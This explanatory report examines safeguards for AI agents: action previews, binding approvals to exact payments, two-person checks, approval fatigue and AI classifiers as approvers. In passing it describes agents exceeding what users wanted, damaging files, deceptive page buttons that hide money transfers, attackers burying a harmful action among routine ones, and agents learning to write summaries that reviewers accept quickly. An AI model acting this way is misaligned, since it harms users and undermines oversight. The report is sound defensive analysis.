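Reversibility is the hardest of these figures to compute. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses handwritten rules that specify, for each tool, which action would undo its effect and what would be lost. The software looks for a way to undo each step, scores the step from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible), and gives the whole sequence its lowest step score. A sequence that changes a booking and then emails the customer would score 0 if the rules class the email as irreversible.

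When Kang and colleagues blocked every action that scored below 0.8, agents completed their tasks better in only eight of 18 combinations of AI model and type of work. On airline bookings, the task-completion score of the model that had done best without the block fell from 0.66 to 0.54. That measure doesn't account for harm, so some of the blocked actions may have been harmful. Still, many irreversible actions are what the customer wants, and a low score seems better suited to a warning in the preview than to an automatic veto.

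### Effects outside the copy

A sandbox preview can show effects only on the systems it includes. When a company deletes a customer's record, its billing software might cancel a subscription and its marketing software might send a farewell email, but a preview of the database alone would show neither. According to the documentation for Knative, an extension of Kubernetes for running online services, its dry run contacts no external systems and starts no programs. A change can therefore pass the dry run and fail as soon as it goes live.

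One remedy is to refuse a preview that the software can't compute safely. Kubernetes rejects a dry run that would trigger an add-on with side effects, unless the add-on can suppress them. Cordon either blocks tools that can't describe their effects or records that an action has gone beyond Cordon's control. If a company has to use such tools, the preview should list each connected system and mark its effects as unknown, since an approver could take a blank to mean no effect. If the company controls the connected systems, it can also stage their outgoing messages.

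A preview option may carry out the action it is meant to preview. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for a command that deletes logged user events, describes a "force" option much like the one in Google's design rule. But it warns that the option doesn't work yet and that every request deletes the events permanently. A programmer or agent that knew only the general rule might leave "force" off to get a harmless count, and erase the events instead. The page recommends testing the filter with a command that only lists events. A company should test any preview option on a record it doesn't need before relying on it.

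### Changes between preview and commit

Suppose the agent corrects its filter so that it matches only the 40 test records, and the employee approves the deletion two hours after the preview. Meanwhile, a colleague has turned one test record into a real customer's account, and another has mislabelled 500 customers as tests. If the software runs the filter again when it carries out the deletion, it will delete those 500 customers. If it deletes the 40 records from the preview without checking them again, it will delete the new customer. The software should save the 40 record numbers and delete a record only if it is on that list and is still a test record.

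HashiCorp warns of the same problem with Terraform and tells users to check the final plan again before applying it. Ideally, the software makes this check part of the write. A separate check failed when Zheng and colleagues forced a change between the check and the write. In a more natural test, where other programs changed the data at random moments, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with a separate check immediately beforehand, compared with 66% in one busy configuration with no check. A company that can't modify its database software would still gain a lot from a last-minute check, although an attacker who can time a change could exploit even a short gap.

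Checking only the record to be deleted can miss a change elsewhere. For example, a customer might place an order, which the company stores in a different table, just as the software deletes the customer's record. Zheng and colleagues reproduced this problem with files that other records referred to. A check added to the deletion command caught existing references, but when a new reference arrived during the deletion, the software deleted the file in all 100 trials, even though it was still in use. The problem disappeared when deleting a file and adding a reference to it both required locking the file's record first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion.

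The explanation an agent receives after a blocked action affects what it does next. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small AI models. When the software reported only that the record's version had changed and supplied a copy that could be out of date, the models tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time. When it named the failed condition and gave its current value, they did so 1.6% of the time. The database can block the repeated attempts too, but each one takes time and may create another request for an approver.

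### Approving one action and executing another

A preview can also look accurate but show the wrong action, for instance if the software builds it from the agent's own summary. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page with a button labelled "Save draft" that actually transfers money to a stranger. If a confirmation box repeats the label, the user sees only a request to save a draft. The paper's browser instead reads the recipient and amount from the form it is about to send, displays them outside the web page so that the page can't alter them, and compares them again when it sends the form.

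In 24 test scenarios, this design stopped attacks that an ordinary confirmation box let through. Irshad and colleagues used a simulated approver that read the details and refused suspicious requests, so their tests show that the right information reached the approver, but not how often a busy employee would act on it.

An approval can also cover more than the approver saw. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some widely used systems, including ChatGPT Actions, tie approval to the general tool rather than the exact command. Permission to use a payment tool could then cover a different amount or recipient than the preview showed. Some systems let the approver edit the action before accepting it. The software then needs to generate a new preview, because the old one describes a different action.

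A digest stored with the approval, as in the UT Austin lecture, reveals any later change to the action. The software can also execute a stored copy of what the approver saw. For example, Terraform can save a plan to a file and apply it later. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, this guarantees that the changes match the approved ones. The file can contain passwords in readable form, so it needs protection too. For payments, Arcjet recommends that the software store the approved details and take the amount from them, so that nothing the agent sends later can change it.

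Payment law already requires something similar. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, part of an EU regulation, requires the code that authorises an online payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, and any change to either invalidates the code. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, says the code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees. If software swapped the amounts of a $3,000 payment to one supplier and a $30,000 payment to another, the total and the payees would stay the same. The example company should therefore tie its approval to the full list, with the amount and account number for each supplier.

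## Does a second approver catch errors the first one misses?

Tying an approval to exact amounts and accounts ensures that the company pays what somebody approved, but that person may have approved a mistake. The usual remedy is a second approver. How much this helps depends partly on whether the software ensures that two people really are involved, but mostly on how those two people work.

### How software enforces the rule

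The software records who made each request and who approved it, so each person needs their own login. If three clerks share a login, the records don't show which of them acted. A clerk with two logins can make a request with one and approve it with the other.

Nobody may approve their own request or their own edits to someone else's. An approver who changes $3,000 to $3,500 has in effect written a new request, which somebody else must approve. Each approval should also expire and work only once, as in the UT Austin lecture's example.

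Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, now has approval rules for AI agents. A business can give its agent an API key, a credential that a program uses to identify itself, and tag the key as belonging to an agent. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists six actions that need a person's approval by default when an agent attempts them with such a key: creating a refund, cancelling a subscription, converting currency, and three ways of sending money out of the account. Stripe holds the action, tells the agent that it needs approval, and sends a request to reviewers the business has chosen. If a reviewer approves, Stripe completes the held action itself, so the agent cannot substitute a different one. If the reviewer refuses, or nobody approves within 14 days, Stripe does not complete the action.

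A business can delete these rules or adjust them, for instance so that only refunds above a certain amount need approval. An administrator could therefore delete a rule, make a payment and then restore the rule. To prevent this, the business can require approval for changes to the rules.

Some gaps remain for the business to close. Stripe's default rules apply only to tagged keys, so a developer who gives the agent an ordinary key bypasses them. Stripe also treats the agent's key and the account's administrator as separate actors, so a business with only one user can require approval for what its agent does. But that user could tell the agent to send a payment and then approve it, which is a useful check on the agent but means only one person has authorised the payment. For two-person approval, the business would have to stop whoever instructed the agent from approving the payment.

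Fourteen days is also much longer than the 15 minutes in the UT Austin lecture. Reviewers need some time to respond, but a supplier's account or an invoice's status can change in two weeks, so the recheck just before the commit matters more.

### Stopping a thief and catching a mistake

Two-person approval has two purposes, which require different things of the second person. One is to prevent unauthorised actions. An intruder who has stolen one clerk's password can request a payment but can't complete it, and a dishonest clerk needs either an accomplice or an approver who doesn't check the request. For this purpose, the two people can talk freely and read the same documents, because they don't need to judge the request independently.

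The other purpose is to catch errors the first person missed. Talking to each other can make that harder. If the first clerk says, "It's the $30,000 invoice for the chairs," the second may look for a chair invoice with $30,000 on it and find the one the AI agent misread. A forged change of bank details is also an error-detection problem, at least inside the company, because both approvers are honest and have the authority to pay.

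Nearly all experiments on double checks measure error detection. Their results are often disappointing, but they don't justify letting one person move large sums alone.

### What happened when nurses checked twice

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where rules often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) discusses two studies by a team at Macquarie University in Australia, one in a simulation and the other on real wards.

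In the simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour sessions. The researchers planted errors in the medicines and randomised the order in which the nurses did single checks and independent double checks. In an independent double check, each nurse separately checked details such as the drug and the dose. Across 640 opportunities to detect an error, single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%, but a double check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

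Only experienced nurses gained from the second check. Among those with at least five years of clinical experience, detection rose from 63.2% with single checks to 82.5% with double checks. Less experienced nurses had a higher detection rate than experienced nurses with single checks, at 73.0%. Their rate with double checks was 67.0%, a drop that could easily be chance.

In the study on real wards, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. The hospital required an independent double check for most medicines, and its policy explained each step. Of the 3,563 observed doses that needed a double check, only 36 (1%) got an independent one. Another 92.5% got a primed check, in which one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. The remaining doses got an incomplete check or none.

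The researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates are high because they include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and wards, they found no significant association between double checks and fewer errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting time spent looking for that nurse.

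This is fairly good evidence that primed checks achieved little at this hospital. We can learn almost nothing from it about independent checks, because only 36 doses had one. The comparison is also imprecise, because only 231 doses went without a full double check. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase.

Double checks looked more useful when nurses could choose whether to do them. Nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 such doses, and those had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. The nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most valuable. But the doses they chose may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

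Two reviews of earlier research also found little evidence that a second checker helps. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) covered 13 hospital studies, only three of them good quality. One of those three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 examined whether patients came to less harm. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) looked outside healthcare and found nine studies: two in aviation, three on chemical manufacturing, and four psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the nine. Westbrook is also an author of this review, so much of the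 sceptical evidence comes from one research group.

Some evidence does support a second check. Douglass, Elder and Watson's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) describes a simulation with emergency and intensive-care nurses in which 7 of 21 pairs assigned to double-check found the planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single checks. Two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

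Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. An American children's intensive-care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines had no increase in errors or deaths in a study of 4,417 children over 40 months. A study of that size could still miss a small increase in rare events. Nurses in the simulation said that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. This objection is weaker in an accounts department, where an invoice can usually wait an hour and software can hide the first clerk's answer from the second.

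### How independent are two people?

In the simulation, a single nurse missed 33.7% of errors and caught 66.3%. If a second nurse's misses were unrelated to the first's, both would miss 33.7% of that 33.7%, or 11.4% of all errors, and the pair would catch 88.6%. The actual pairs caught 77.7%, about half the improvement over a single nurse that full independence would bring.

Engineers who estimate how often people make mistakes in places such as nuclear power stations call their field human reliability analysis. They have a standard way to allow for related errors. Under what they call "high dependence", if the first person misses an error, the second misses it too with probability

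(1 + *N*) / 2.

If *N* is 33.7%, the second nurse would miss 66.9% of the errors the first missed. Together they would miss 22.5% of all errors and catch 77.5%, almost exactly the trial's result.

The formula comes from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann wrote in 1983. It gives five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine them into one, in which the second person's chance of repeating a miss is

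*a* + (1 − *a*)*N*,

where *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. A second check then brings 1 − *a* times the improvement that a fully independent one would bring, so high dependence halves it. For the nurses' miss rate, the five levels give these results:

| Dependence | *a* | Second person repeats a miss | Pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 33.7% | 88.6% |
| Low | 0.05 | 37.0% | 87.5% |
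| Moderate | 0.14 | 43.2% | 85.5% |
| High | 0.5 | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 66.3% |

The close match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks. Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the values of *a* and recommended revising them when data became available, but according to Yang and Park, engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Choosing "high" after seeing the trial's result also means picking the best fit from five levels. The trial is imprecise too, so even if single checks catch exactly 66.3%, its margin of error for double checks allows any *a* from about 0.3 to 0.7.

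The match also disappears when the nurses are divided by experience. High dependence predicts that double checks would catch about 75% of errors among experienced nurses and 83% among the others, but they actually caught 82.5% and 67.0%. No value of *a* can produce the 67.0% figure, because the formula assumes that the first person checks as well as they would alone, so a second person can only add to what the first has caught. A company can still reasonably plan on a second check giving about half the theoretical improvement, but only as a rough starting point until it has measured its own approvers.

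Yang and Park began to replace the old values with measurements from students operating a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates of *a* ranged from 0.2 to 1. Each estimate depends on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so the estimates don't apply directly to a second approver.

Two people can miss the same errors even if neither influences the other, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose half of all errors are easy to see, and each person catches 95% of those but only 38% of the hard ones. One person would catch about 66% overall. Two people working separately would catch almost all the easy errors but only 62% of the hard ones, or about 81% in total. Hard errors could account for much of the trial's shortfall.

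A second approver may also miss an error because both people misunderstand the situation in the same way. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), written for engineers who assess nuclear plants, distinguishes slips from mistakes in understanding. If a person who understands the situation presses the wrong button, a second error is no more likely than before. But if they have misunderstood the situation, later actions are likely to be wrong too, until new information makes them reconsider. Another person or a long delay may not be enough to correct the misunderstanding, because a whole organisation can share it.

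For payments, this suggests that a second clerk is much better at catching an extra zero than a forged letter. A clerk who reads the same letter may well believe it too, but one who phones the supplier gets new information. Whaley and Kelly also warn against routinely applying the handbook's formulas, which were meant for small steps such as turning a switch, to whole tasks. Approving a payment involves many such steps, which is another reason to treat the 77.5% as a rough guide.

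### Less effort when responsibility is shared

People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. There were signs of this in the nurse trial. According to Westbrook, an individual nurse was 10% less likely to detect an error when working in a pair. Double checks still had a higher detection rate, since a nurse's partner could catch what they missed. The effect was strongest among the less experienced nurses, who caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

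If sharing the work reduced the first nurse's detection rate from 66.3% to about 60%, the second nurse must have caught roughly 45% of the errors the first nurse missed. By this estimate, the first nurse's loafing explains about a third of the gap between the real pairs and fully independent ones. The rest comes from errors that both nurses tend to miss and from any loafing by the second nurse.

In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people working alone or with a partner monitored an automated system and cross-checked its work while doing other tasks. When partners expected only the team to be evaluated, each made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each did about as well as people working alone, and the pair together did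 better than one person.

A 25% drop in the share of failures each person finds wouldn't by itself cancel the benefit of a second person. If one person working alone would find 60% of failures, two people who each found 45% would together find about 70%, as long as their misses were unrelated. Since Cymek's pairs showed no advantage, the partners probably missed many of the same failures, although a laboratory experiment can also fail to detect a modest difference.

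Loafing doesn't always occur. In Cymek's *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), people searched simulated X-ray images for the letter E. In the first experiment, people in pairs knew a partner would inspect the same images but never saw the partner's marks. They searched for as long as people who worked alone. One person alone found 39.8% of the targets. At that rate, two people working independently should find about 64%, and the pairs found 70.9%.

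The individuals in pairs happened to find more targets than the people who worked alone, so the pairs' result doesn't show that they did better than two independent people would. Two independent people with those higher rates would find about 73% of the targets. The pairs found 70.9%, which is close enough to suggest that their members' misses were almost unrelated. That makes sense for a search task, where people often overlook a target by chance, and it suggests that second approvers would be good at catching similar errors, such as a misplaced decimal point. The pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of three in 320 images compared with 1.6 for one person.

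In Cymek's second experiment, the second inspector saw marks supposedly made by the first. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, but after that every target was left unmarked. Second inspectors spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, and first inspectors spent 8.9. The second inspectors still found about as many of the unmarked targets as people who worked alone.

Cymek contrasts this with earlier experiments on quality control in a simulated chemical plant, where second checkers who could see a reliable partner's results checked much less and missed more defects. Those checkers also had two other tasks to do at the same time, which may explain the difference. An approver in an accounts department is probably more like them than like someone whose only task is to look for the letter E.

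The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a study from the Technical University of Berlin, 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students who checked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those who worked alone found 4.2.

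Both groups spent about the same time on each board and looked at almost the same area, so the students who followed the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them. They may also have been out of practice, because they had found nothing new for three quarters of the session while the others found defects throughout. Either explanation would apply to a clerk who has just approved 500 correct payments from an AI agent. The study was small, and its result depends on only five defects.

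### Designing the second check

To keep the second check independent, the software can hide the first approver's answer until the second has given theirs. It also needs to hide the AI agent's answer, because if both clerks start from the agent's proposal, neither check is independent. For an invoice, the second approver might see the purchase order, the delivery record and the contract, and type in the amount owed and the last four digits of the account. The software then displays the exact payment. If the figures agree, the approver can authorise it. If they don't, the payment stops.

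Only 1% of double checks at the hospital in Sydney were independent, despite a written policy requiring it, so it is better to have the software enforce independence. However, there is limited direct evidence for hiding the first answer. The nurse trial compared independent double checks with single checks, not with primed double checks. In the last quarter of the session, Cymek's pairs found 70% of the targets when the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks and 67% when the marks were visible, a difference too small to mean much. Hiding the answer probably matters most when approvers are busy and the first answer is usually right.

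A company should also record each approver's performance and share the results with them. Real errors are too rare for this, since someone who checks a fifth of the example company's payments would see only about four of its 20 errors a month. Weapons in luggage are also rare, so airports insert fake images of them into X-ray scans. The company could similarly add test payments with known errors, as long as its software can never send them to a bank. After 60 test payments, a measured detection rate of 66% would still have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The time an approver spends on each payment is easier to measure, but the students who checked after the robot took as long as the others and found less.

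These test results are also a better basis for choosing approvers than years of service, because the more experienced nurses caught fewer errors alone. A good checker also has to feel free to refuse a payment. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, reviewed checks at a British nuclear operator and found people who relied on others to spot errors and were reluctant to challenge a superior. A junior clerk is therefore a poor choice to check the finance director's payments. If the two approvers disagree, the payment should stop until someone resolves the disagreement, because a second approver adds little if the first can overrule them.

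Approvers also need enough time. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened double checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, or had no second nurse available. It recommends requiring the checks mainly where the risk is higher.

Suppose the example company's clerks check the AI agent's payments with no other safeguard, and the nurses' detection rates apply to every kind of error. The first check would reduce the monthly loss from $204,000 to about $69,000. A fully independent second check would reduce it further to $23,000, but with high dependence, about $46,000 would remain, a saving of about $23,000 a month. At five minutes for each of 10,000 payments, the second check would take 833 hours and cost about $33,000 at $40 an hour, which is more than it would save.

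If the second approver instead checked only payments above $10,000 and those to new or changed accounts, they might review 800 payments a month. These would include all six oversized payments and all eight falsified accounts. The second check would save about $21,000 and cost about $2,700. Even if the second approver believed every forged letter and missed all the falsified accounts, the check would save about $18,000, because the oversized payments cause most of the loss.

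## What happens when approval requests are frequent, and can an AI be one of the approvers?

Checking 800 payments a month instead of 10,000 saves time, and it may also lead people to check each payment more carefully. People who answer many approval requests tend to pay less and less attention to them, a decline known as approval fatigue. Much of the recent evidence comes from software development, where an AI agent may ask a programmer for permission to run a command dozens or hundreds of times a day.

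Many programmers turn the requests off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, have switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to users' files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the requests showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

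A long run of approvals doesn't show that people trust the agent. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A company that relaxed its rules because clerks had approved the last 500 payments might be relying on approvals that the clerks gave without checking.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

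Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous request when nearly all the others are harmless. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

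The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall, because testers who approve everything without reading it probably get through more requests. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since even testers early in a session approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

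The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows from the totals:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Together they stopped 943 commands, so adding the person raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. By the formula engineers use for dependent checks, the dependence was about 0.6, slightly above "high". Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but some commands were evidently hard for both people and the classifier.

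### Would a trained approver do better?

The testers had little at stake, and the requests interrupted work they were trying to finish. Someone who approves large payments might see 40 a day, have the contract at hand, and have to answer for mistakes. If that person caught 66% of errors, as a single nurse did in the medication simulation, adding them to the classifier would raise detection from 89% to about 92% with the same dependence between their errors and the classifier's, or 96% if the errors were independent. The study doesn't establish whether a trained approver would reach 66%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems an organisation relies on.

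Anthropic sells the product that did better in its own study. The software developer Simon Willison finds it plausible that the classifier works better than constantly asking a person for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

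People did much better in an experiment with everyday actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. The requests described each action in plain language, and unwanted actions were common, so participants had more reason to read carefully than Anthropic's testers did.

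For a second group, an AI model approved the routine actions, which cut the requests from 18 to 10. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, so fewer requests didn't make them stricter. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, and some of the unwanted actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing to allow each type of action, forbid it or be asked about it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. Having people write rules evidently doesn't help much if they leave most of the decisions for later.

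### Whole plans and single commands

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to carry out individual actions. People are willing to object when they can compare a proposal with what they want.

However, these rates don't show that people catch more errors in plans. A user may reject a good plan because they prefer another method or have thought of something to add. A low rejection rate can also be correct, since a perfect approver at the example company would approve 99.8% of payments. A fair test would be to put the same error in a plan and in a single command, then count how many people notice it in each.

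Many payment errors can't appear in a plan, because a plan such as "Pay every approved invoice due this week" contains no account number or amount. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Making that assumption about a payment plan would be costly if the agent later misread an invoice.

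The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and then, separately, of the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Similarly, the example company could have a manager decide which invoices to pay and an approver later authorise the exact list of amounts and accounts. If the company also wants approval for a single step, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that the request restate the original instruction and show what that step and the earlier ones would do together.

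### Checks during a task

An early mistake can spoil everything an agent does afterwards, so a check halfway through may save more work than one at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that chooses when to ask. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the first error after a check occurs at step *m* with probability

*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>(1 − *p*).

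For each place the error could be, the model adds up the time needed to find it, correct it and redo the later steps. More checks reduce this time but take time themselves. The model works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time.

In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Intermediate checks reduced the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds. They shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

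The experiment measured time rather than safety. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look for one. The model also assumes that a check always reveals any error present. Nobody lost money or data, so the only consequence of finding an error late was the time spent redoing the work.

The time savings probably wouldn't apply to a batch of supplier payments either, because one wrong payment doesn't make the next one wrong. But if the agent enters a false account number in the supplier file, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account, so checking that change early could save much more time.

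### Reviewers who are confident and wrong

People can miss errors even when they are trying to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained an error that automatic checks revealed, and in two an error that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 errors that the checks missed and that had a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

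In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own work. But only 35 of the main evaluations produced evidence of the error, and in five of those the participant didn't recognise it. One program, for instance, ignored refunds when it calculated a member's bill. Testing it with a cancelled charge didn't reveal the error, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Approvers told to "check the payment carefully" could likewise choose a check that misses the error, which is another reason to have them work out the amount owed for themselves.

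People looked more closely after an obvious failure, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a task with a visible error, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence of how quickly attention fades. Results improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how they had done, though their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the gain, but the gain is also consistent with regular feedback helping approvers.

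A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, in each of which 12 employees of a large technology company supervised or reviewed a web-browsing agent. In the first, the agent calculated how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

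The researchers then tested three kinds of summary. When participants saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65% of wrong answers, compared with 39% when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks, but several participants who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

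For the third study, the researchers built the list into a full display with links to the evidence. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it and 35 of 48 with the ordinary display, effectively no difference. They were faster when they correctly rejected a wrong answer, taking 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the ordinary display.

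One possible reason is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the agent was wrong. Ticks in a payment preview could mislead an approver in the same way if they came from the agent.

### How many requests one reviewer can handle

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who catches a dangerous action with a probability that depends on *n*, the number of requests so far:

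*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. When *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 70% at the 40th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of them labelled as needing approval or blocking. Software scored each action for risk, allowed the low-scoring ones, and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer. Dangerous actions passed without review when the software sent too few, and the reviewer approved them when it sent too many. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy was to send 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the software sent everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to send 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the software sent everything.

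Turan's model involved no real reviewers, and its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% later. At those rates, reviewing fewer requests would catch more dangerous commands only if the requests selected for review included more than about 29% of the dangerous ones (5 divided by 17). That isn't a demanding standard for software that picks out unusual payments.

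Suppose the example company has one approver who works 20 days a month and starts each day fresh, with a capacity of 25. Reviewing all 10,000 payments means 500 a day, with less than a minute for each. Turan's formula gives an average detection rate of 27%, so the approver would catch about five of the 20 errors. Reviewing only the 800 payments that are large or go to new or changed accounts means 40 a day, and the average detection rate rises to 94%. Those payments contain only 14 of the errors, but the approver would catch about 13 of them. The numbers depend on an invented fatigue curve, but the example shows how an approver can catch more errors by reviewing fewer payments.

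Attackers can also exploit a reviewer's limited capacity. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one harmful action after 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent 26%. A fraudster could similarly submit a stream of small, correct invoices before the forged one.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and grouping related actions for review. They also suggest treating missed test errors as a sign that a reviewer needs rest, but warn that such monitoring can become workplace surveillance and that reviewers may focus on scoring well instead of finding errors. If a developer trains an agent on which actions people approved, approvals from tired reviewers count as successes, and the agent may learn to write summaries that people accept quickly.

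### An AI as one of the two approvers

An AI approver doesn't tire, and it can examine every payment. It may also raise few false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier, two-stage version of the classifier. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, and a slower review of the flagged actions reduced that to 0.4%. At a rate of 0.4%, an AI approver would hold up about 40 of the example company's correct payments a month.

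The slower review also let more dangerous actions through. The two stages together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concluded that the classifier was better than no approval but arguably worse than a person who checks every action carefully.

Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so differences in their work or habits may explain part of the gap.

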